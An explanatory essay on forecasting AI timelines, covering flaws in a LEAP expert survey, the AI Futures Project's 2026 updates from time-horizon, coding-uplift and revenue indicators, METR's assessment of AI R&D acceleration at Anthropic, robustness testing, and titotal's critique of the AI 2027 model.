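The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel survey had a subtler version of this problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The report then presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities.

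The share of a panel that someone expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. They expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 percent to choose it by mistake or out of disagreement if it doesn't. The share they should expect is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10, or 18 percent, nearly twice the probability they gave. Some panellists probably answered the literal question about the share while others gave a probability, in which case the pooled figure mixes the two.

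The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reports that the institute chose the wording so that it could later score the answers, and that it still said the problem did not affect its main findings. The post recommends asking panellists directly how probable they think each scenario is.

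## Combining current indicators in one forecast

The AI Futures Project published forecasts in April, August and November 2026, with enough detail for readers to trace how new evidence changed the predicted dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave forecasts each time, and Brendan Halstead added his own from August. They use the same model, but each forecaster chooses his own settings and then adjusts the output by judgement.

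### From an indicator to a date

The AI Futures Model starts with the automated coder, the AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing its human software engineers. To date this milestone, the model works out how much effective compute it requires. Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles it. There are four steps:

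1. Estimate how an indicator, such as the time horizon, rises as effective compute grows.
2. Choose the value of the indicator that an automated coder would have, and find the effective compute that goes with it.
3. Project effective compute forward, using forecasts of computing power, human research staff and the help that AI gives them.
4. Find the date when the projection reaches the requirement.

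A forecaster can project effective compute over time, then estimate the indicator from effective compute. This lets them slow the trend if data-centre construction slows, or speed it up as AI takes over more of the research. Extrapolating the indicator directly over time would be simpler, but it would assume that whatever drives the trend stays the same.

The forecasters express effective compute as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August they estimated that the leading AI scored 161 points and that this was rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, it would take two years to reach a requirement of 191 points.

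Later milestones depend heavily on research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying. An automated coder can write an experiment quickly but still choose a poor one. In the model, AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and better taste speeds up the search for better algorithms. This loop leads to the superhuman AI researcher and then to top-expert-dominating AI. The model runs many simulations, each with settings drawn from a forecaster's ranges, and the results form a probability distribution.

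### Time horizon

Until August, time horizons alone set the requirement for an automated coder. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because AI systems succeed more often on shorter tasks. METR (2026) cautions that both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they aren't independent measurements.

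Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo's median estimate was an 80 percent horizon of three years until April, when he cut it to one year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that possibly no finite horizon would be enough. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. An AI could therefore pass tests made up of year-long tasks and still leave human engineers plenty to do.

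Whether doubling times stay constant or shrink can affect the forecast even more than the horizon required for automation. Suppose the 80 percent horizon is one hour now and automation requires 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Reaching that takes 11 doublings, or 44 months if each takes four months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it takes 27 months, and the horizon would exceed any finite length within 40 months. Tripling the required horizon would add six months to the constant-rate forecast but only two to the accelerating one.

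The argument for such acceleration is that someone who can handle a project that takes several months needs few new skills to handle one that takes several years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepted this argument in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), but expected the effect to come late for AI. He gave a 10 to 15 percent chance that, before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, the effect would make progress twice as fast as he expected. He estimated Kokotajlo's figure at about 35 percent.

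Today's horizon is also hard to measure, because the best systems succeed at nearly everything in METR's older set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate of the doubling time is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that no variation in the analysis changed it by as much as 10 percent. A systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at four months per doubling, that would change when the trend reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

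METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR staff had AI systems design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

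OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on real internal research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. That puts the 50 percent horizon at roughly three hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated from its tests for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year. A forecaster can allow for this gap with a fixed delay if real work trails the tests by a constant factor, but if the gap is growing, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI could replace engineers.

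Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success is growing, and points to slow progress since June at the 80 percent level. Near the 50 percent level, OpenAI's figures look closer to METR's trend. With a curve of the kind METR uses, they imply very roughly 1.5 to 2.3 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, compared with 1.75 if it doubled every four months. Seven months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is growing, particularly if the mix of tasks changed as the agents improved.

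### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so AI's contribution is the excess over 1. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that this excess grows exponentially:

*time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))*

Suppose uplift is 1.5 now, the target is 5, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months. The excess has to rise from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. Doubling the whole uplift instead would give a little over ten months, because it wrongly counts the engineers' unaided speed as AI's contribution.

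In August Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives May 2028 as the arrival date of an automated coder. The target is easier to guess than a time horizon, and errors in it change the forecast only slightly. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the arrival date by less than four months.

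Present uplift is much harder to estimate. A METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to Anthropic's staff survey in April averaged 4. Using Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the automated coder is 44 months away if present uplift is 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4.

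Staff surveys are weak evidence for the level of uplift. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. The surveys may be more useful for estimating the growth rate. If employees always report twice the true excess, the exaggeration cancels out when the forecaster calculates how fast the excess is doubling.

The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. But the later survey followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's long-term trend. The forecasters therefore treated the model as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached its level, which raised the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it again to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

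Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer uplift from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, the uplift in researchers' total output is above 2 in all of Kwa's economic models. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

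### Revenue

Revenue serves as a proxy for capability, on the assumption that customers pay more for more capable AI. The model fits an exponential curve relating the leading developer's annual revenue to the ECI score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in the score. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first builds an automated coder.

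That guess has very little evidence behind it. The forecasters expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold growth. At the forecast rate, two people whose guesses differ by a factor of ten will get dates 14 to 17 months apart.

Combined revenue can also seem to accelerate when no company is growing at a faster rate than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if both companies keep their old rates. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this effect by tracking only the leading developer, though the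 leader can change.

### The April and August updates

The table shows the forecasters' medians after they adjusted the model's output. The November row is for a later milestone, so the full shift was larger than the difference between the dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
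| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The April changes came mostly from time horizons. METR had revised its set of tasks and tested several new models, and the fast growth since 2024 had continued. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowers the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's settings and to 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

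In the one-hour example with steady doublings, Kokotajlo's two changes would shorten the wait from 69 months to 44, and the faster doubling accounts for 19 of those 25 months. His actual median moved by about a year and a half. The doubling time came from data that others can check, but the change in the required horizon was a personal judgement, and another forecaster equally impressed by Opus 4.6 could have left it unchanged.

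In August, the forecasters changed their methods more than their evidence, adding uplift and revenue to the model as indicators. Each forecaster runs the model separately with each of the three indicators, then combines the resulting distributions in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift. The indicators are therefore alternatives within the model, and the mixture's probability for each date is a weighted average of the probabilities from the three runs.

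Such linear pooling suits rival hypotheses, but horizon, uplift and revenue are all evidence about one quantity, the effective compute that an automated coder needs. If they agree and their errors are at least partly independent, the combined forecast should be narrower than the forecast from any one of them, but a linear pool of three identical distributions is exactly as wide as each one. Kokotajlo adjusted for this by hand, narrowing his final forecast slightly because the three methods agreed.

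Kokotajlo also moved his forecast a month earlier because of a fourth method, which compared actual events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop that the group published in 2025. He judged that events were unfolding at about 75 percent of the scenario's speed. At that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Lifland and Halstead instead adjusted the model's forecast toward later dates. Lifland did so to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet and for a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

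These adjustments affected the late dates most. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians were 26 months apart, but Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90 percent until October 2070.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The November forecasts were mainly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, but said a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

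The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

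METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is much less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts METR raised about its own estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

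Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Outside forecasters therefore have to treat the headline figure partly as expert judgement.

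The assessment still gave forecasters information that public data couldn't, because it included unreleased models. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

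### The November update

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80 percent of a twofold acceleration to AI, on a multiplicative scale, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation with METR's figures of 1.3 and 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4.

This factor measures the progress of AI as a whole, which is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't automatically get more of it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, yet METR estimated only about a twofold effect on the company's overall progress. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

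Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the earliest dates, the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
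| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, which assumes software can keep improving itself without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

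The last method is a form of Bayesian updating because it discards simulated futures that don't match what happened. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, gives a later date because that speed-up implies slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

But filtering on 1.7 treats METR's guess as an exact measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 percent of simulations have a true speed-up near 1.7 and the other 96 percent have one near 1.2. Suppose also that METR would report about 1.7 half the time in the fast group and, because its methods are noisy, 5 percent of the time in the slow group. The likelihood ratio of 10 raises the fast group's share from 4 to 29 percent, whereas filtering raises it to 100 percent. A fairer calculation would keep all the simulations and weight each by how likely METR would be to report 1.7 if that simulation were correct.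 This would probably give a later date than February 2027.

The August model may itself be wrong, since it gave less than a 4 percent chance to something that seems to have happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for faulty settings and missing mechanisms but reached no strong conclusion. If the model underestimated how quickly AI would begin to help with research, its large majority of slow simulations is a less reliable prior, which is a reason to move the forecast earlier than this calculation suggests.

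The forecasters compared the November results without using a formula to combine them, gave the most weight to METR's assessment, and judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and thinks people who changed their forecasts a lot in November should have made many of those changes months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the acceleration.

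### How separate the indicators are

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called it surprising and somewhat encouraging that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is more encouraging the less likely the three forecasts are to be wrong for the same reason.

All three indicators depend heavily on coding. METR's horizons come largely from software tasks, uplift measures how much AI speeds up software engineers, and much of the recent growth in revenue comes from coding tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. If AI turned out to be far better at coding than at the rest of research, all three would make it look more advanced than it was. This matters less for the automated coder than for later milestones, which depend on research taste.

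The dates also depend on the same later steps of the model. All three methods use one projection of effective compute, so a wrong forecast of data-centre building would shift all three dates together. One person chose the settings for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but they concede that they may have leaned towards dates they already believed.

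The indicators carry some separate information, because they can diverge. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* predicted for that point, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, while revenue had reached 80 percent. Revenue later overtook the prediction. Part of the gap arose because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Still, customers may pay for AI that writes routine code or answers questions but does little to speed up research.

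Of the three indicators, revenue is probably the most independent, since it doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks or on employees' impressions. It is also the hardest to connect to an automated coder. Time horizon and uplift overlap more, and the forecast already included METR's horizon trend when uplift was added. Agreement between those two should therefore narrow the forecast only a little.

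The November methods overlap even more. Most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so their five or six dates in 2027 and 2028 provide far fewer independent confirmations than that. METR's acceleration estimate was 1.4 when it included all developers. If a later analysis cut the acceleration from 2 to 1.4, the AI-driven part would fall from 1.7 to about 1.3, and the straight-line extrapolation and the filtered model would both give later dates.

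### Updating by judgement

Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast combines similar evidence without a formal model. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. After the release of GPT-5 he lowered these to 15 and 45 percent.

Greenblatt did this although progress had been faster than usual. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he had considered much faster progress a serious possibility, with 50 percent horizons reaching eight hours by August. Companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and several very large training runs had not produced a big jump. Forecasters update on how results compare with what they expected,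 so progress above the historical trend can still disappoint them.

Greenblatt explained the lower figure for 2029 with a chain of steps. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028, which would require doublings every 96 days. He thought going from there to automating research engineering would probably take more than a year, and automating the rest of research perhaps another three to eighteen months. He took into account that AI's help with the work could shorten these gaps.

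The 2025 results also gave him a reason to raise the forecast for 2033, because a fast trend had lasted longer and seemed less likely to stop soon. He decided this didn't outweigh the missing jump, so he took ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and moved five to 2029–2032 and five to later dates or never.

A reader can follow Greenblatt's reasoning and dispute a step, for example by expecting a shorter gap between month-long tasks and full automation. But he gave no likelihood ratio for GPT-5 or for the missing jump, so nobody can calculate how much his forecast would change if either piece of evidence were wrong. With the AI Futures Model, readers can calculate how much changing one of its settings would change the forecast, although in November people again used judgement to weigh the results and set the final dates.

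Greenblatt reversed direction in 2026, concluding that AI was already more useful than he had thought and expecting faster progress that year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reported that AI could handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's horizon if the results were easy and cheap to check. He had expected only about four times longer. He also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as METR's, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly.

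## Testing whether a combined forecast is robust

A forecast is robust if reasonable changes to its inputs, structure or underlying evidence move it only a little. A robust forecast isn't necessarily accurate. Sarma and colleagues cite studies, based on limited data, in which past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. That forecast is very stable, but it was wrong in 1980. A fragile forecast can also turn out right by luck. Robustness tests are still useful because forecasters can run them long before AGI arrives and learn which of their choices the forecast depends on.

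### Changing one input

The simplest test varies one input across the range a reasonable person might choose and holds the others fixed. The table shows this test for Davidson's model of elapsed time and effort. The central version, which counts calendar years, gives a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 1.5% to 8.9% |
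| What counts as a trial | Calendar years, researcher-years or computation | 4%, 8% or 15% |
| Starting date | 1956 or 2000 | 4.2% or 4.8% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 or 1 | 3.6% or 4.2% |

The first-trial probability affects the forecast most, so a forecaster with limited time should work on the reference classes used to estimate it rather than on the number of virtual successes.

Changing one input can also have a larger effect when another changes too. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the starting date to 2000 adds less than a percentage point. With 1/100, Davidson finds that the same move raises the estimate from 9 to 12 percent, or from 15 to 25 percent if researcher-years are the trials. The full range of 1 to 18 percent comes from changing several inputs together. The low end uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gives no weight to computation and assigns a 20 percent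 probability to AGI being impossible. The high end uses 1/100, puts 80 percent of the weight on a start in 2000 and relies heavily on computation.

In the simplified version of Cotra's model described earlier, a thousandfold change in the computation required moved the date by only 8 to 13 years. Sarma and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they call models based on computing power extremely sensitive and say that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift Cotra's dates by decades. The dates are still very uncertain, though, because the biological estimates differ by far more than a thousandfold.

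### Changing the structure

A forecaster can vary every input and still miss an error in how the model combines them, so the next test is to rebuild the model on different assumptions. Dividing AGI into as many as a hundred tasks changed Davidson's estimate by less than a factor of two. But those versions had similar structures, each assuming only that at least one task was unfinished, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is robust.

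Kokotajlo ran a more demanding test in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With his settings, the model predicted an automated coder in about 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last, and in 2034 if growth was steadily exponential. When he combined exponential growth with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the prediction moved to 2030. He wasn't sure he should hold his other settings fixed, because someone who expects steady growth may also interpret a given time horizon differently. Changing a model's structure often means re-estimating some of its inputs.

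### Leaving out a strand

The third test is to remove one strand of evidence and recalculate the forecast. In the invented example with an 8 percent prior and two overlapping strands, the forecast was 34 percent. Dropping either the capability trend or the coding speed-up lowers it to 26 percent.

A forecaster who removes the trend must also restore the speed-up's original likelihood ratio, which was lowered to 1.5 because the forecaster already knew about the trend. Keeping the 1.5 gives about 12 percent instead of 26, which greatly overstates the trend's importance.

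It also helps to remove overlapping strands together. In the example, removing either strand alone lowers the forecast by eight percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 26 points, back to the prior.

The same test works on pooled forecasts. Combining Epoch AI's five models, using the average weights its staff gave them, gives a 29 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050. Removing Cotra's model and scaling up the other weights lowers the figure to 11 percent, so over half of the pooled estimate depends on that one model. Removing Davidson's model instead raises the figure to 36 percent.

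Epoch AI's five judgement-based forecasts give a much steadier combined result. Removing Samotsvety's forecast, which had the largest weight, lowers the pooled chance only from 57 to about 55 percent. But the result would also stay steady if the forecasts shared a mistake, so this test can't rule that out.

### Looking for shared assumptions

To find shared mistakes, a forecaster can list the assumptions that must hold for each strand to be evidence about the arrival date, then look for assumptions that appear on every list. The three indicators in the AI Futures Model, for example, all depend on one projection of effective compute.

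Continued investment is on nearly every list. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes it, although AI research has been through "winters" before. They say a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause another. A forecaster can test this assumption by changing it for all the strands at once. Suppose the 34 percent forecast assumes that investment continues. If the forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that investment collapses, and that a collapse would cut the chance of transformative AI to 10 percent, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 10, or about 29 percent.

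Spending can also look like more independent evidence than it is. The largest technology companies planned to invest over $300 billion in 2025, which suggests they expect a great deal from AI. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most are often the ones predicting the earliest dates. Counting both their forecasts and their spending would therefore count much of the same opinion twice. Some companies may also be spending out of fear that a competitor will build transformative AI first.

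### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long critique of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a level each forecaster chose. The AI Futures Project replied in full that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

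titotal's main target was a growth curve to which the model gave about 45 percent of the weight. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings that will ever happen take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon then becomes infinite. titotal objected that this happens on the same date whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or only 15-nanosecond ones.

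The AI Futures Project replied that doubling speed should depend on how capable AI is, so an AI with a tiny horizon should also start with very slow doublings. The arithmetic supports this reply. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If doublings take 4.5 months by the time the horizon is 15 minutes, the first one must have taken nearly 17 years, and the horizon becomes infinite more than 160 years after the start. titotal had changed the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time, which isn't sensible.

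His complaint about the 10 percent figure is harder to answer. The April 2025 model used it as a fixed value, but changing it to 5 percent lengthens the 45 months to 90, and 15 percent shortens them to 30. Lifland gave the figure a range in the next version.

titotal also fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, on which the superhuman coder arrived within a year, in ten years or never.

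The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique, but argued that theory favours accelerating growth. It reasoned that an AGI that can do whatever human experts can do will succeed at tasks of any length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. The group also argued that longer projects need few new skills, and now thinks it should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45 percent.

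The argument from infinite horizons shows that growth has to speed up at some point before AGI, but not whether this happens in the next two years or only at the very end, which a forecaster needs to know. Lifland tried to fill this gap by estimating how hard various doublings were, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They implied that each doubling is about 7 percent easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30 percent easier between weeks and years. By his estimates, the model's curve accelerated too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

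Readers who distrust the curve can set its probability to roughly zero when running the code, as *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, describes. Lifland said that this makes a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, but that the chance is still above 10 percent for readers who accept his other choices.

#### Running the model backwards

In one test, titotal ran the model backward in time to compare its output with what had happened. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1. When titotal ran it back to 2022, that factor fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down.

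The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the amount by which the factor exceeded 1, but the code interpolated the whole factor. He expected a superhuman coder to speed up research by a factor of 8.5. Halfway to that point, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, when the intended formula gave 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The model had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then, and fixing the bug made the median nine months later.

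The accelerating curve also fitted past time horizons much better after the fix. The AI Futures Project admits this was largely luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it. It also warns against relying too much on such tests, since METR's early data are sparse and come from different kinds of tasks.

#### What the simulations left out

The model's second version started from AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to those scores, but the simulations instead used each forecaster's own date for reaching the target score. The group replied that the write-up had mentioned adjustments, and made this clearer.

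The write-up had also reported that the assumed maximum score hardly affected the result. But it tested only maximums between 1.75 and 2.25, all above the target of 1.5. titotal pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. A sensitivity test can be misleading if its range leaves out the values that would change the answer.

A widely shared graph of time horizons didn't come from the model either, and the group later found a separate bug in the graph. The group apologised, but noted that the model's typical path was lower in 2025 than the graph's. New results that seemed to support the graph would have looked like even stronger support for the model.

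The AI Futures Project fixed the problems that two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, had found in its forecast, along with a few it found itself. With Lifland's settings, the fixes moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The median was clearly not robust, but the corrected forecast still supported the more modest claim that 2027 was a serious possibility.

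### The December 2025 redesign

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, and the group said its views had changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence.

With every setting at its median, the old model predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicted December 2031. The group broke down the larger gap, about five years.

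| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years. Much of the largest item came from an assumption the group hadn't noticed it was making. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, although new ideas usually get harder to find. Varying the old model's settings wouldn't have revealed this assumption, because none of them controlled it.

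The new model gave only a 9 percent chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. Varying the settings of one model can therefore produce a range that is much too narrow. Lifland had allowed for this in April 2025. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the model gave, partly because he suspected mistakes he hadn't found.

The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the group's old most likely year, 2027, with its new median. The median can be years later than the most likely year when a distribution has a long right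 tail.

New evidence then moved the dates earlier again. A commenter on the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues noticed that the new forecasts fell between the original ones and those of late 2025. Anyone who saw only the headline dates could have mistaken the 2025 corrections for evidence that AI progress had slowed sharply.

### Too few outside checks

titotal found the nine-month bug in his spare time, which suggests that organised checking would find more. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's later model of how AI speeds up its own development. They want independent teams to attack the main assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as researchers do in climate modelling and macroeconomics. These teams should not depend on the companies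 whose progress they forecast.

The review also argues that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods seem less independent than that, because the forecasters share so much news and so many models. The review acknowledges that all the methods share serious limitations and draw on a narrow set of disciplines, and it recommends bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge common assumptions. It summarises published work and does not test any model. Language models drafted most of its text, which researchers then checked and revised.

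### How wide a forecast should be

If a forecast keeps failing these tests, the obvious response is to widen it. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so anyone with a narrow range has to believe that many equally capable people are wrong. Most of those people have wide ranges.

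Kokotajlo's forecast at the start of 2026 for top-expert-dominating AI had an 80 percent range from 2027 to beyond 2050, even though he has a reputation for expecting AI very soon. He gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later still. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away.

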